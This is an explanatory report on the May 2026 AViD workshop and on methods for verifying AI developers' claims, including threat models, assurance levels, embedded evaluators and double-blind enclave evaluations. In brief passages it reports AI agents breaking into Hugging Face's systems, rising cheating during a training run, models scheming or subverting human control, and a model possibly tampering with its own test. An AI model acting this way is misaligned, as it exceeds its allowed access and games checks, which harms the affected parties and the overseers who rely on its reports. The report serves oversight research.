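# The AViD workshop of May 2026 and the verification of AI systems

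## What was the AViD workshop, and what problem did it address?

The Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD) was a one-day research meeting in San Francisco on 17 May 2026. Two nonprofits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, held it, and more than 100 researchers and engineers attended. Outsiders often cannot check AI companies' claims about how they train and run their systems, because the evidence is inside models and data centres that the companies keep closed. The workshop brought together people from machine learning, cryptography, computer systems and hardware security who are looking for ways to check such claims without revealing the companies' secrets.

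Most of the public record of the day comes from the organisers. FAR.AI put up an event page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), and published a recap, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), on 31 May.

Researchers call the field "AI verification", which can mislead computer scientists. To many of them, "verification" means formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that software or hardware meets its specification. *Apr May 2026 AI Security via Formal Methods* (2026), a newsletter about such proofs, says that the emerging field uses the word differently, though its researchers want to recruit people with formal verification skills. In the newer sense, verification is any process by which one party checks another party's claim about an AI system, whether using mathematics, special hardware or physical measurement.

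### A secret on each side

Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether a new AI model will help a user build a biological weapon. The auditor has written several hundred test questions and wants the model's answers.

The developer's secret is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Training is long and expensive. Inference, the use of the finished model to produce answers, costs far less. Anyone who copies the weights gets the product of the training without paying for it and can retrain the model to drop its safeguards, so developers guard the weights more closely than almost anything else.

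Auditors keep their test questions secret because a developer who has seen them can train the model to answer those particular questions well, and the score then measures preparation for the test. Test material on weapons can also be dangerous in itself. The organisers of AViD note that private evaluations may include sensitive or even classified data.

The obvious arrangements all have flaws. If the auditor sends the questions to the developer's servers, the developer can read them, and the auditor has no proof that the answers came from the model the public will use. If the developer sends the weights to the auditor, the developer has to trust that no copy remains after the test. A neutral host could hold both the questions and the weights, but then both sides have to trust the host, its staff and its computers. In practice, outside evaluators have only partial access. The independent evaluation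 groups METR, Apollo and SecureBio already work with leading developers, as does the UK government's AI Security Institute. But *AViD Workshop 2026* describes external evaluators as short of resources and poorly placed to see how developers build their models.

Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, which builds privacy software, spoke at the workshop about audits in which neither the developer's model nor the auditor's questions are handed to the other side. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that an audit institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way in August 2026.

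Cryptographers call the party making a claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier. When a developer claims that a set of answers came from the model it sells, the developer is the prover and the auditor is the verifier. The roles reverse when the auditor claims, for instance, that its test software will send out only the scores, which the developer has good reason to check. If a method protects only one of them, the other has no reason to take part.

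How hard the check is depends on the threat model, a statement of who might cheat, what they control and what they can do. For example, the developer's claim about its answers could be easier or harder to check depending on who is suspected of cheating.

- The suspect is an outside hacker who has swapped the model on an honest developer's server. The developer's own monitoring may be enough to catch this, and the auditor can believe what the developer reports.
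- The suspect is an employee with legitimate access. Now the monitoring has to resist someone who may help to run it.
- The suspect is the developer. Nothing its own software reports counts as evidence, unless something outside the developer's control vouches for that software.
- The suspect is a state that owns the data centre and can take chips to a laboratory. Even hardware that vouches for software is then open to attack.

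A method that works well against a hacker can be useless against a state, so "verified" means little without a stated adversary. On the event page, the organisers ask for designs that still work when an untrusted operator runs the infrastructure. In their recap, they judge that reports from trusted chips are probably not enough on their own against a state that controls the building. Some researchers start from harsher assumptions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper from the University of Oxford, specifies a gateway device for an AI data centre that does not need a processor trusted by both Prover and Verifier. The device relies instead on simple parts such as passive splitters in the optical fibre.

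Several of the methods at AViD share one building block, the commitment. This is a short cryptographic fingerprint that ties a party to some data without revealing the data. In the simplest version the developer takes the weights *w*, adds a long random number *r*, and feeds both into a hash function *H*, a public procedure that turns input of any length into a short string:

*c* = *H*(*r*, *w*)

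With the common function SHA-256, the result *c* is 32 bytes long, which fits on one line of text, even for a model whose trillion weights, at two bytes each, fill two terabytes. The developer hands over *c* and keeps *r* and *w*. The commitment is binding because nobody knows a feasible way to find different weights that give the same *c*. It is hiding because a reader has no practical way to work out *w* from *c*.

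The random number matters most when the hidden data is easy to guess. If the auditor committed to "yes" or "no" without one, anyone could hash both words and see which hash matched. With 256 random bits mixed in, finding the answer this way would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

In the example, the developer would commit to its weights and the auditor to its questions before the test starts. Neither could later claim that the test used a different model or different questions. A year later, a regulator could compare the model on sale with the committed weights to check whether it is the one that passed.

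A commitment fixes which weights the developer has named, but it does not show that those weights produced the answers, which is the hardest part. A dishonest developer could commit to a cautious model and run a different one during the test. Tying the fingerprint to the actual computation requires verifiable inference, the general name for methods of showing that a given output came from a given model and input. A second problem is that changing even one weight in a trillion produces a completely different fingerprint, so this test alone cannot distinguish a developer who compresses a model to serve it more cheaply from one who has tampered with it. The organisers' agenda for the workshop listed open questions that included how to tell harmless optimisation from manipulation.

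### The hosts, the programme and the speakers

FAR.AI is a research nonprofit that runs a regular series of meetings on AI safety. Its list of *Past Events* includes AViD among its specialised workshops, alongside an April 2026 conference in Berkeley on AI control, the study of safeguards that still work when the AI itself is trying to defeat them. The Center for AI Safety does its own research and supports other researchers with workshops, competitions, fellowships and a computing cluster, according to its *Field Building Projects*.

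Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants for work on AI risk, was also involved, but its role is less clear. Its logo appears beside those of FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety on the recap's cover image, though the text lists only those two as hosts.

The organisers describe AViD as colocated with the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which has met since 1980 and is one of the leading conferences in computer security. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, scheduled the 47th symposium for 18 to 20 May at the Hilton San Francisco Union Square, with the symposium's own workshops on 21 May. AViD took place on the Sunday before the symposium and seems to have been a separate event. The date was probably chosen to suit people who were already coming to the city, because the workshop needed cryptographers and chip-security specialists as much as AI researchers.

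The organisers listed four goals on the event page: to give researchers in these separate fields a place to present recent work, to compare proposals along with their assumptions and threat models, to start new projects by introducing researchers to collaborators and funders, and to build a community across the disciplines. The programme had invited talks, short lightning talks by selected participants, break-out discussions, and a session of posters and demonstrations. The intended audience included independent evaluators and research funders.

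The agenda was largely a list of open questions, many of them about failure. The organisers asked how a secure computing environment could fail noticeably rather than be silently compromised. On training, they asked how to detect large unreported training runs, and how to count computation when one model produces the training data for another. They also asked about the theoretical limits on what an observer can infer from physical signals such as timing and power use. A separate heading covered attacks on the verification systems themselves, including what the organisers call shadow execution. The concern was that a weak verification system can be worse than none, because it may open a new route for attackers or make an evader appear compliant.

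The methods discussed fall into five families. Confidential computing runs code in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about its secret inputs. Recomputation means running a recorded computation again and comparing the results. This can be difficult because AI systems are often non-deterministic, meaning the same input can give slightly different results on different runs. Analog sensors measure physical traces of computing, such as electric current, from outside the chip. The fifth family is formal verification.

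| Participant | Affiliation in the recap | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Koen van der Veen | OpenMined | Audits in which neither side shares its secret |
| Amean Asad | Confidential AI | Fitting the largest models into confidential computing |
| Bing-Jyue Chen | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Faster zero-knowledge proofs of inference |
| Roy Rinberg | Harvard University | A prototype for recomputation that copes with non-determinism |
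| Anjay Friedman | RAND | Secure logs of inputs and outputs for later recomputation |
| Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp | MATS | Power signatures of AI chips |
| Adam Chlipala | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Cheaper formal verification of software and hardware |
| Quintus Kilbourn | Flashbots | Hardware supply chains and open-source hardware |
| Shahin Tajik | Worcester Polytechnic Institute | Detecting physical tampering |
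| Mauricio Baker | RAND | Memory challenges and proofs that memory has been erased |

The event page lists eleven speakers. Five of them appear in the table: Tajik, Rinberg, Chlipala, Chen and Kulp (with RAND as his affiliation). The other six are Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, Abbey Chaver of the funder Coefficient Giving, Pascal Berrang of the University of Birmingham and Zeroth Research, Vasisht Duddu of the University of Waterloo, Miles Brundage of the audit institute AVERI, and Ari Juels of Cornell Tech. The recap does not report what any of these six said. It does mention that research groups at Birmingham and at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed using zero-knowledge proofs to show how much computation went into training a model, but it does not name anyone in connection with the Birmingham work.

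FAR.AI announced AViD as a closed-door event under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Everything was off the record for the press. Two weeks later, the organisers announced that the full playlist of talks was on YouTube. The speakers may have agreed to publish their talks while the rule still protected the discussions. The recap also names the people who led discussion in two of the break-out sessions, presumably with their consent, but the other participants' arguments in those sessions are not public.

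The workshop's organisers write that participants repeatedly described higher-assurance AI infrastructure as becoming technically feasible, thanks to advances in confidential computing, cryptographic proofs and formal methods. This conclusion should be given less weight because the organisers report no vote or dissenting views, and people who accept an invitation to a verification workshop are more likely than most to think verification can work. The organisers do acknowledge that many of the approaches are not ready for use at scale, and that a sound system will probably have to combine several, since each can fail in its own way. They come closest to setting a priority when they discuss proving which version of a model is running, which they consider both commercially useful and possible with current methods. They leave evidence about training mostly to future research.

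### Earlier meetings

The field is young and has had few meetings. On 13 August 2025, the first night of the USENIX Security Symposium in Seattle, FAR.AI held an evening social for security and hardware specialists titled "Can we verify AI safety claims?" The invitation, *FAR.AI Social*, estimated 50 to 75 attendees and listed a short talk by one of the hosts, Aidan O'Gara, a doctoral student at Oxford who also makes hardware security grants for Longview. The social shared much of its agenda with AViD: confidential computing, tamper resistance for AI chips, power sensors, and proofs about training. Like AViD, it was held beside a large security conference. Its framing was narrower, since the invitation focused on whether AI developers were following the rules. By May 2026, FAR.AI had added the needs of customers and insurers to those of regulators.

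Two meetings took place in Berkeley before AViD. *The Technical AI Governance Hackathon*, from 30 January to 1 February 2026, was for building verification and compliance tools. The other was a two-day workshop that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, initiated in the spring of 2026 or shortly before. Naci Cankaya, a researcher in the MATS programme who took part, described the workshop in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

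About 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits attended. They focused on international agreements on AI between powers that do not trust each other, a more specific target than AViD. According to Cankaya, they mostly agreed on what a first working system should look like. The prover would declare its workloads, the jobs it says its chips are doing. The verifier would check these declarations using devices that technicians can add to an existing data centre, outside the chips, and a separate computing cluster that lets very little information out. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. The group also discussed whether to build demonstration devices from smart network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or custom-programmed chips, which are more secure.

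The participants disagreed about whether verification would change what governments do. Some argued that the main reason to race ahead is fear that the other side will cheat, and that reliable verification would remove that reason. Others answered that governments currently believe they gain more from acceleration than they risk, and that the ability to check compliance would not be enough to change their minds. Cankaya also reports that the AI safety community in mainland China was only beginning to form, and that a community working on treaty verification there was "essentially nonexistent". Tools for mutual inspection were therefore being designed almost entirely by one of the sides that would have to accept them.

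Kulp attended the Berkeley event and then spoke at AViD, which suggests that few people were working in the field. Cankaya called the field tiny and short of both talent and money.

### Grants, jobs and what came of them

The organisers' recap ends with a list of openings because the field was short of people and money. The organisers offered quick research grants on the workshop's topics, with applications due by 8 June, eight days after the recap appeared. CAISH, an AI safety group in Cambridge, England, was to run a week-long summer hackathon where participants could pitch to funders and employers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had a call for proposals that covered AI verification and offered winners $10,000, plus help finding a team and funding to carry out the proposal. The hardware engineering firm Amodo, the startup Lucid Computing and the research institute RAND were hiring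 people to build prototypes. Heron Security kept a list of further openings in AI security.

The largest commitment on offer was an incubator at Coefficient Giving, for people willing to start or join an organisation. It appears to be the programme that Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* describes. Participants are paid for between six months and two years, at their current salary up to a cap, to study one problem and plan how to address it. Ideally they then ask for a grant to launch a project that could grow to $10 million or more. The first intake is about the security of powerful AI, and one of its six listed problems is "secure compute verification", which means checking that large computing jobs comply with the law or with international agreements. A place in the programme does not guarantee funding for the resulting project.

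The documented products of AViD itself are the recordings and the recap. On their pages, the organisers name no grant recipients and describe no project that began at the workshop, although starting new collaborations was one of its four goals.

Two of the employers on the list did have hardware running by that summer. On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support verification tools. Amodo later published *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), which reports that Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and that Lucid Computing operates a testbed where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo does not connect either project with AViD, and both companies were already recruiting for prototype work when the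 organisers wrote their recap.

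## Who wants evidence about AI systems, and about which claims?

AViD's organisers describe two kinds of demand for evidence about AI systems. Independent auditors want to check one company's safety claims on behalf of its customers, its regulators and the public. Rival developers and governments might want to check each other, because each would slow down only if it could see the others slowing down too. Auditors already have work to do, but nobody has yet signed an agreement between rivals, who would need much stronger evidence.

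### Auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessment of AI companies as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. A few had early or deeper access, usually under confidential contracts that each developer negotiated separately. Developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The assessments covered systems at one point in time, and companies often updated a system afterwards without letting the evaluators look again.

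Testing a finished model also misses what happened before it was finished. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally, and much depends on the company's own monitoring. Apollo gives the example of OpenAI's AI agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to MINT Lab, OpenAI later found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible. Three outside researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings through METR in August 2026, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

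### Rivals

The case for coordination rests on the developers' own statements. *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes OpenAI as suggesting that a joint slowdown might be useful at "critical junctures", to leave time for technical safety work or for society to adapt. Leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also said publicly that slowing down together would be preferable.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way to check such a slowdown. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he asked every leading developer to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and said Anthropic would do it whether or not others did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a hostile reply to the essay, quotes the passage.

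An example with invented numbers shows the value of checking. Two developers each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Without checks, each developer scores higher by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and each scores 1.

Now suppose each side has a probability *p* of discovering that the other is secretly racing, early enough to start racing again itself, which leaves both with 1. Cheating on an honest partner then earns, on average,

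4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*

This is less than the 3 points for honesty when *p* is above one third. If racing alone were worth 10 points instead of 4, *p* would have to exceed seven ninths, or about 78%. Verification therefore has to be better when a side can gain more by cheating.

The example is also relevant to the dispute at the Berkeley workshop. If a government thinks it is better off when both sides race than when both slow down, no value of *p* will change its choice.

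### The claims and the secrets behind them

A developer could in theory settle many doubts by publishing everything. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic will not do this because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The information a check would expose depends on the claim being checked.

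- **"This is the model the auditors tested."** Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford raised this problem at a policy conference in March 2026, which FAR.AI's staff describe in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026). An operator may switch between versions, serve a compressed model at busy times or update it silently, and users have no reliable way to tell. Checking puts the weights at risk, and perhaps the operator's methods for running the model cheaply.
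- **"We ran the safety tests we reported, and left out no bad results."** The checker needs internal test records and may need to run the tests again, which can expose dangerous questions and answers.
- **"Our safeguards are on."** Details of how filters screen users' messages would help an attacker get past them. Users' conversations may be exposed too.
- **"No earlier version of this model schemed against us during training."** Apollo argues that outsiders cannot check a claim like this from public information. They would need unfinished versions of the model, its training data and long records of its reasoning.
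- **"We did not train the model for this forbidden purpose."** The evidence is in the training data and code, which a competitor could copy.
- **"This training run used no more than a stated amount of computing."** A rival who learned the amount and saw the resulting model could estimate how efficient the developer's methods are.
- **"No training run exceeded this size."** The verifier has to account for all the developer's chips, including those working for customers or, in a state's data centres, for the military.

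The last claim is much harder to check than the one about the audited model. A developer needs evidence about only one computation to show which model gave an answer, but it needs evidence about everything its chips did to show that no large run took place. The verifier also has to be confident that it knows about all the chips.

### How much assurance is enough?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor accepted without verification. They designed the levels for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

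| Level | Time and access | What it can miss | Cost and readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with and without safety filters, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; feasible, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more; partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, computing records and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
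| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and training data, and authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring, collusion and tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, inspection of weights and surprise visits to facilities | Evasion methods that the system's designers do not know about | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

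At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and use a statistical signature to check that the model on sale is the one they examined. They still assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

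AAL-3 drops that assumption. Auditors watch major decisions as they happen and use compute accounting, a systematic record of how the company uses its computing power, to look for undisclosed training. They have to assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would still refuse to rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

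At AAL-4, several independent teams would use signed reports from hardware, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and offer bounties to whistleblowers. The paper calls the result "treaty-grade" and suggests that it may be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. Its dates for the top two levels depend on large investments starting soon, and its cost figures are, by its own account, very uncertain. Most of the methods discussed at AViD belong to the top two levels, since an auditor who accepts a company's word on most things has little use for a cryptographic proof.

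### Laws, pledges and visitors

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits a legal duty. Its law SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits every year from 1 January 2028 and to publish summaries. According to MINT Lab, Carly Tryens of the audit institute AVERI complained that such rules require security and privacy during audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them. AVERI supported the Illinois bill and develops audit methods, so it has an interest in how that gap is filled.

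The federal commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

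In December the White House added deadlines, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. No date has been set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract.

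By then, some evaluators were working inside the companies. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions.

The first large test of that arrangement came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to take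 METR's word for what the missing evidence shows.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Its questions include whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Apollo negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

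These terms look narrower than the employee-level access for outside evaluators that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot does not meet the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Neither company's arrangement amounts to AAL-3, which would give auditors authority to examine anything and require someone other than the audited company to pay them.

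### Are trusted people enough?

For one company under one legal system, developing cryptographic proofs or putting sensors on power cables is largely unnecessary if the company lets trustworthy outsiders work on site and ask questions. People can judge whether a test is any good or whether managers ignored a warning, which no proof about a computation can do. Contracts can bind the visitors to secrecy, and a court can punish a company that lies to them. Financial auditors have long worked with sensitive records on similar terms.

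Gyges argues that METR in particular cannot do the job because it has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These are serious problems, but the solution is mostly better institutions, since better cryptography would not make METR more independent. A law could guarantee access, and Miles Brundage has suggested a rule under which companies pay for auditors but do not choose them.

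Auditors embedded in a company still depend on the company's own systems. For example, they cannot tell from a log of training runs alone whether a run is missing. Embedding also protects the developer's secrets better than the auditor's, because the model weights stay in the building but the auditor's test questions run on the company's computers.

The objection fails between rival states because no court could punish both governments for false declarations, and neither is likely to give the other's inspectors employee-like access to its best models. Export controls may already restrict what foreign nationals can see. Using domestic evaluators would not solve the problem, because China would have to trust an American nonprofit working in an American company's offices, and the United States would have to trust a Chinese evaluator in a Chinese company's offices.

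Anthropic's redactions suggest how much would have to be hidden from inspectors. Anthropic withheld evidence from publication because it might speed up other developers, and the same evidence would be valuable to a rival government for that reason. Inspectors could take home what they learned. A device that reported only whether a training run stayed within an agreed limit would reveal far less, but both sides would have to be able to trust it.

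## Can an auditor test a model without either side revealing its secrets?

Confidential computing is one candidate for such a device. The developer's model and the auditor's questions go into the hardware-protected area, called an enclave. The test runs there, and only the result that both sides agreed on comes out. The evaluators who tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way in August 2026 still had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require.

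### Checking what an enclave is running

Much of the demand for enclaves comes from organisations that rent computers from cloud companies. A cloud company could read a customer's data while processing it, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the joint technical report on the August test, calls protection against the first danger privacy and protection against the second veracity.

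Memory encryption keeps the enclave's data private. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read, including the cloud company's, so someone who copied the memory would get only encrypted data. The processor destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk.

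Veracity is harder, because the customer needs evidence about a machine that may be on another continent. Remote attestation supplies it in five steps.

1. **Identity.** During manufacture, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
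2. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. In a common scheme, each new measurement also includes the previous one. If *L*₃ is the third layer and *m*₂ is the measurement so far, then *m*₃ = *H*(*m*₂, *L*₃). A change to any layer changes every later value.
3. **The signed report.** The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys for communication. The chip then signs a report containing the measurements, the new public key and a random number that the user has just chosen. The random number shows that the report is not an old one. The public key stops an operator from showing the user an honest enclave's report and then directing the user's data to another machine.
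4. **Comparison.** The user compares the measurements with those of software it has approved. To get the expected values, the user builds the software from its public source code, or relies on someone else who has done so. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives exactly the same program. Otherwise the user learns that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.
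5. **Release.** If everything matches, the user sends its data through a channel that only this enclave can decrypt.

A company can automate the last two steps. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a key server that holds the keys to encrypted data and model weights, and releases the keys only to a machine whose report passes the check. Whoever runs the key server therefore decides which software to trust. Anthropic was also exploring letting other parties inspect the code and run their own key servers.

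The user still has to trust the chip maker. Someone could forge a report if the secrets in the chip leaked or the maker mishandled the keys it uses to certify chips. The chip's lowest-level software is also closed source, so the user cannot rebuild it and has to trust Intel or AMD. Trask and colleagues point out that this software is the same for every customer, which prevents an operator from altering it to target one of them. They say the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantees. A bank renting servers may accept that, but a government whose rival designs the chips probably would not.

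Even without collusion, the software inside the enclave can have flaws, because a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved software allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in and change the code after the enclave has produced a valid report. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe, in the enclave system that WhatsApp uses to run AI features on private messages. Enclaves also give limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, which is one reason the workshop covered tamper detection and open hardware.

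Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also help against a model that tries to interfere with its own test. If the model altered its weights or the test software, they write, the measurements would stop matching and the machine would halt. The enclave would have to keep measuring during the test, because the measurements in the steps above describe software as it loads and would miss a later change.

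### Two secrets in one enclave

The organisers' recap includes little about the methods in Koen van der Veen's AViD talk on confidential audits, but *Double Blind Evals*, which he co-wrote, describes a method in detail.

An audit has two users who want protection from each other as well as from the cloud company, so an ordinary enclave is not enough. The problem is simple to solve if both users can read the program in advance. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check the signed report and send in their balances.

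In a model test, parts of the program are secret too. The developer's inference code may contain valuable methods for running the model efficiently, and the auditor's grading code may show what the auditor is looking for. But neither side can safely approve code it has not read, because the code could leak that side's secrets.

Trask and colleagues propose restricting what the hidden code can do. Even the most valuable inference code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which public libraries like PyTorch and JAX provide. The developer shows the auditor most of its code and blacks out the sensitive parts. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The auditor learns that the hidden code cannot send out the test questions, but not how the developer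 has combined the operations. The auditor can black out parts of its own code on the same terms.

The list limits where hidden code can send data but does much less to limit what it can compute. Additions and multiplications are enough to build a neural network, so a dishonest developer could in principle hide a safety filter that its public product lacks. The auditor's questions would stay secret, but the result would be misleading. To rule this out, the auditor needs either to see enough of the code to understand what it does or to have evidence that customers get their answers from the same code.

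### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the test for Google DeepMind on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The test consisted of two evaluations of the same model. In one, AVERI, the audit institute, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be especially harmful in Singapore. OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software used to submit and approve code.

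The AILuminate questions came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Trask and colleagues worry about accidents as well as cheating, because questions that reach a developer's servers can end up in its training data unintentionally. To their knowledge, no outside evaluator has ever received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to keep a benchmark secret.

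The enclave was a virtual machine (a software-defined computer within a larger one) in Google's cloud. Intel's TDX technology encrypted its main memory. The virtual machine had one Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that does most AI computing, with 80 gigabytes of memory and its own confidential mode. The model weights entered the enclave through an encrypted connection.

In the procedure that Trask and colleagues set out, both sides check the enclave first and then the code. The side that rents and starts the enclave gains only the power to switch it off. Both sides then request a signed report and compare the measurements. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on. Both then upload their real material and their code, with any redactions. Each side reads what it can of the other's code,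 checks whether syft-restrict has cleared the hidden parts, and sends the enclave its approval. The enclave runs the code only once it has both approvals. It then sends the result to one side or both, as they chose when they submitted the code.

In the AILuminate evaluation, only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers, and its staff graded them. Carly Tryens writes in AVERI's pilot report, which MINT Lab summarised, that Google then received a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method can work but not how safe the model is.

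Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, said it took no compensation for the work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. AVERI also helped write AILuminate's criteria for harmful answers.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents the test as the first in which two organisations used enclaves to protect real secrets from each other. That is a significant step, but "frontier-class" is a generous description of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had been generally available for over a year and which Google had described as the cheapest model in its family. Google's willingness to put those weights in an enclave is weak evidence that it would do the same with its best model, or in someone else's data centre.

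### The cost in time and people

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%. They take this figure from Nvidia's 2023 description of the H100 and give no measurement from the August test. They say the main difficulty was human coordination, especially legal agreements and code review.

An earlier trial supports them on this point. In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) held a rehearsal without real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the setup. The old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's confidential tests. The enclave was an H100 machine in Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the test, approving it and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data,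 computing and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%.

Those 28 minutes do not include the weeks or months that a company's lawyers and security staff may need before such a call. The researcher who wrote the test could also see the model's full design. This did not matter for GPT-2, but the developer of a secret model would object. The redaction method in the 2026 report is meant to solve this problem.

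After the 2024 trial, participants said they would like something as simple as the padlock icon that shows web users their connection is secure. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still describe this as a long-term goal. The proposal *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* would leave more of the auditing to software. It would put a publicly available language model inside an enclave, where the model could examine a company's private records repeatedly and report only on agreed questions. Both sides could inspect the model beforehand, although inspecting a language model's weights reveals far less about its behaviour than reading ordinary code does.

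### How much did the evaluators have to trust Google?

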